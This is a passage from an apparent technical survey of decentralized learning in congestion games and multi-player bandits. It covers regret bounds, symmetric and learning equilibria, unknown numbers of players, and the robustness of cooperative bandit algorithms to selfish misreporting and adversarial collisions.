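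| Panageas and colleagues, N and K known | $N^{1.3}K^{1.4}T^{4/5}$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Dadi and colleagues | $N^{2.6}K^{2.6}T^{4/5}$ | $5\times10^{16}$ |

These bounds are probably pessimistic. Panageas and colleagues simulated two agents travelling along a chain of nodes with two roads between each pair of neighbours, which gives about half a million possible routes. The gain from deviating fell roughly as $t^{-1/2}$, far faster than the theorem guarantees.

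Even when the average gain is small, the agents can be far from equilibrium in some rounds. If the average gain is 0.001, Panageas and colleagues' result implies that, with 90% probability, the agents are within 0.1 of equilibrium in at least 90% of rounds. An agent can't tell whether they are that close in any particular round.

CongestEXP can converge much faster if the agents start close to a strict equilibrium, in which every agent would lose by moving. Their distance from it then shrinks almost exponentially. In the example with two servers worth 1 and 0.24, the strict equilibrium has all four agents on the first server, so the agents would quickly settle at a welfare of 1 instead of 1.24.

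### Guarantees for every round

Michou and colleagues proved in November 2026 that agents can approach an equilibrium in every round, not just on average. Their result covers symmetric games, in which all agents have the same options and every additional user strictly raises a resource's cost. The expected gain from deviating in round $t$ is at most of order $t^{-1/3}$, wherever the agents start.

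The goal is for the agents to reach the one equilibrium in which they all use the same probabilities. With costs instead of payoffs, agents descend the potential. If they all had identical probabilities from the start, the potential would be convex, with its minimum at this equilibrium. But the probabilities of independent agents diverge, and the potential is then no longer convex. Michou and colleagues add a penalty for differing from the group's average, which makes the potential convex again without moving its minimum.

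An agent can estimate the group's average from the load on the resource it uses. To do this, it must observe loads as well as costs, and know the number of players, N, to turn a load into an average. An approximate N would distort the penalty.

The penalty also makes the algorithm easy to exploit. Suppose the delay on each of two links equals its load, and the other agent always uses link A. The learner's best reply is to use B, where the delay is 1, but the penalty pulls it towards A. Its external regret per round approaches 1 − 1/ρ, where ρ > 1 is the strength of the penalty. With ρ = 2, it ends up using A half the time. When every agent runs the algorithm, external regret is only of order $T^{2/3}$.

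The symmetric equilibrium may also be a poor one. For the two agents on resources worth 1 and 0.1, it is a mixture in which they together earn 0.18 per round. Both would do better in either of the equilibria that put them on different resources, but agents that behave identically can't reach those equilibria.

Resources can also change in response to use. Cui and colleagues introduced Markov congestion games, in which each resource has a state. A crowded road, for instance, is more likely to have an accident that slows traffic in the next round. Their algorithm needs a central coordinator. Etesami (2026) removed the coordinator in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*. Each agent sees the current state and its own cost. The average gain from deviating falls as $T^{-1/4}$ if agents can hold their strategies fixed while they collect samples, and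 as $T^{-2/15}$ if they update after every observation. With a constant of 1, the second rate gives 0.16 at a million rounds.

Both bounds also contain terms that don't shrink with time. They reflect errors in the agents' estimates, how far the game is from having an exact potential, and how strongly one agent can influence the next state. Unless these terms are zero, the bound on Nash regret grows linearly with time.

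### External regret that stops growing

If all agents use the same algorithm, their behaviour is more predictable than an adversary's, and external regret can stay below a constant for any number of rounds T. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, August 2026) proves this for ECHO-OFTRL, an algorithm that works in any finite game.

The algorithm needs far more feedback than the others in this section. After each round, an agent must learn the average reward each of its options would have given, based on the other agents' choice probabilities in that round. An agent that sees only its own reward on one server does not get this information.

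ECHO-OFTRL uses past payoffs to predict the next ones. The simplest prediction is that payoffs stay the same, and a better one also accounts for how they have been changing. This requires taking differences between successive payoffs, and repeating that step N times could amplify fluctuations by a factor of $2^N$. Liu and colleagues therefore smooth each difference with a moving average, which keeps the amplification below e. Prediction errors can then be large only while strategies are changing, and they prove that the agents gain enough from those changes to offset the errors.

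Agents need N to set the number of differences, the smoothing and the learning rate. Their positive regrets add up to at most

$$2^{112}N^{21}\big(1+\log(K+1)\big)^4.$$

For four agents and two resources, that is about $4\times10^{47}$, so the bound is constant but of no practical use.

Simpler algorithms soon followed. Optimistic Hedge chooses options with probabilities that rise exponentially with their past payoffs, and it counts the latest payoff a second time as a prediction of the next. Ha (2026) showed in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that the algorithm's external regret also stays bounded with a fixed step size. The proof doesn't show how the bound depends on N and K. According to a later result, it can grow exponentially with N times K. Ha and Luo (2026) set out to overcome this limitation in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in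 General-Sum Games*.

In Ha and Luo's version, an agent takes smaller steps when it is doing unusually well or unusually badly compared with a smoothed version of its best option. Slowing down when things go well makes the agent more predictable for the others. Each agent's external regret is then at most

$$5120\sqrt N\log K,$$

or about 7,100 in the same example. This is below √T once the game is longer than about 50 million rounds. If the others use a different algorithm, regret is still $O(\sqrt{T\log K})$.

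The base step size depends on N, but an upper bound on N is enough. If the agents know only that there are at most 20 of them, they can use 20. This works because the theorem also covers the game with 16 imaginary agents added, each with a single option that affects nobody, and adding them changes nothing for the four real agents. The theorem's bound rises to about 15,900.

### When the participants are unknown

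Well before most of this work, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a game played once in *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*. The agents don't know how many others take part and have no probability distribution over that number, so each guards against the worst case. They proved that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium of this kind, and that when costs are linear and strictly increasing, every agent is better off if none of them knows the number of players.

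A small example shows why. Suppose three agents choose between two resources. The first has a cost equal to its load, and the second has a cost equal to its load plus 1. If the agents know this, each picks the first resource with probability 0.75 in the symmetric equilibrium, and their average cost is 2.50. If they know only that there are at most five agents and plan for the worst case, they act as if all five were present and pick the first resource with probability 0.625. The average cost for the three agents then falls to 2.44, because selfish agents overcrowd the first resource and planning for more agents makes them spread out.

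*Learning Equilibrium in Resource Selection Games* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2007) studies repeated games with unknown costs. The agents know who is playing and see everyone's choices after each round. The aim is a learning equilibrium, in which no agent gains more than a small ε by abandoning its algorithm, whatever the true costs are.

The agents first explore together until each knows every resource's cost at every load. They then play the best allocation and rotate through its positions so that all have the same average cost. If an agent deviates, the others permanently switch to an equilibrium of the game without the deviator.

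In the four-agent example, rotation gives each agent an average of 0.31 per round. An agent whose turn it is on the second server could move to the first and get 0.25 instead of 0.24. The other three would then stay on the first server for the rest of the game, and the deviator could get at most 0.25 per round. It would gain 0.01 once and then lose an average of at least 0.06 per round, so the threat of this response sustains the rotation.

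Tennenholtz and Zohar (2009), in *Learning equilibria in repeated congestion games*, extended this to all symmetric congestion games, including some in which agents can only partly observe each other. Some asymmetric games have no learning equilibrium, not even an inefficient one. They also showed that no such equilibrium can withstand several agents deviating together, even when each agent uses one resource at a time.

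### Selfish and hostile agents in the collision model

The cooperative algorithms for the collision model assume that everyone follows the rules, but a selfish agent can often gain by lying. Suppose three agents run SIC-MMAB on resources with mean rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and pool their averages. One agent falsely reports an average reward of 0 for the best resource and 1 for the fourth-best. The pooled averages are then 0.60 and 0.73, so the honest agents reject the best resource and leave it to the liar.

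*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) gave the first algorithm with logarithmic regret from which a selfish agent has almost nothing to gain by deviating. The algorithm requires agents to observe a resource's quality even when they collide there. If they also observe collisions, they can threaten to punish a deviator permanently. Regret is then comparable to a central planner's, provided each resource is worth the same to every agent.

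Collisions make punishment effective. Two agents that take turns on resources worth 0.9 and 0.8 each average 0.85 per round. If one deviates, the other can punish it by choosing the better resource with probability 9/17 and the worse one otherwise. The deviator then averages about 0.42 per round on either resource.

Boursier and Perchet also proved impossibility results for agents that see only their own reward, and for values that vary arbitrarily between agents. When values vary, nobody can check what an agent says a resource is worth to it. In the earlier example with three agents and three resources, agent 2 gets 0.25 in the best allocation but would get 0.30 from resource 3. If it claims that resource 3 is worth 1 and resource 2 is worth 0, it gets resource 3, and true welfare falls from 1.55 to 0.75. Boursier and Perchet therefore measure regret against a different benchmark when values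 vary between agents.

Threats don't deter an attacker that wants to do damage. A single hostile collision can disrupt SIC-MMAB. If it happens while the agents are hopping past each other to count themselves, the agent that was hit counts one too many. It then follows a different schedule from the others, which can make regret linear.

*Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions* (Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues, 2022) introduces the RESYNC algorithm for this problem. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of collisions C that attackers cause, up to logarithmic factors, and the agents don't need to know C or the attackers' strategy. No algorithm can do much better, because each hostile collision can wipe out a reward the agents would otherwise have earned. An attacker that collides in a fixed share of all rounds can therefore force linear regret on any algorithm.
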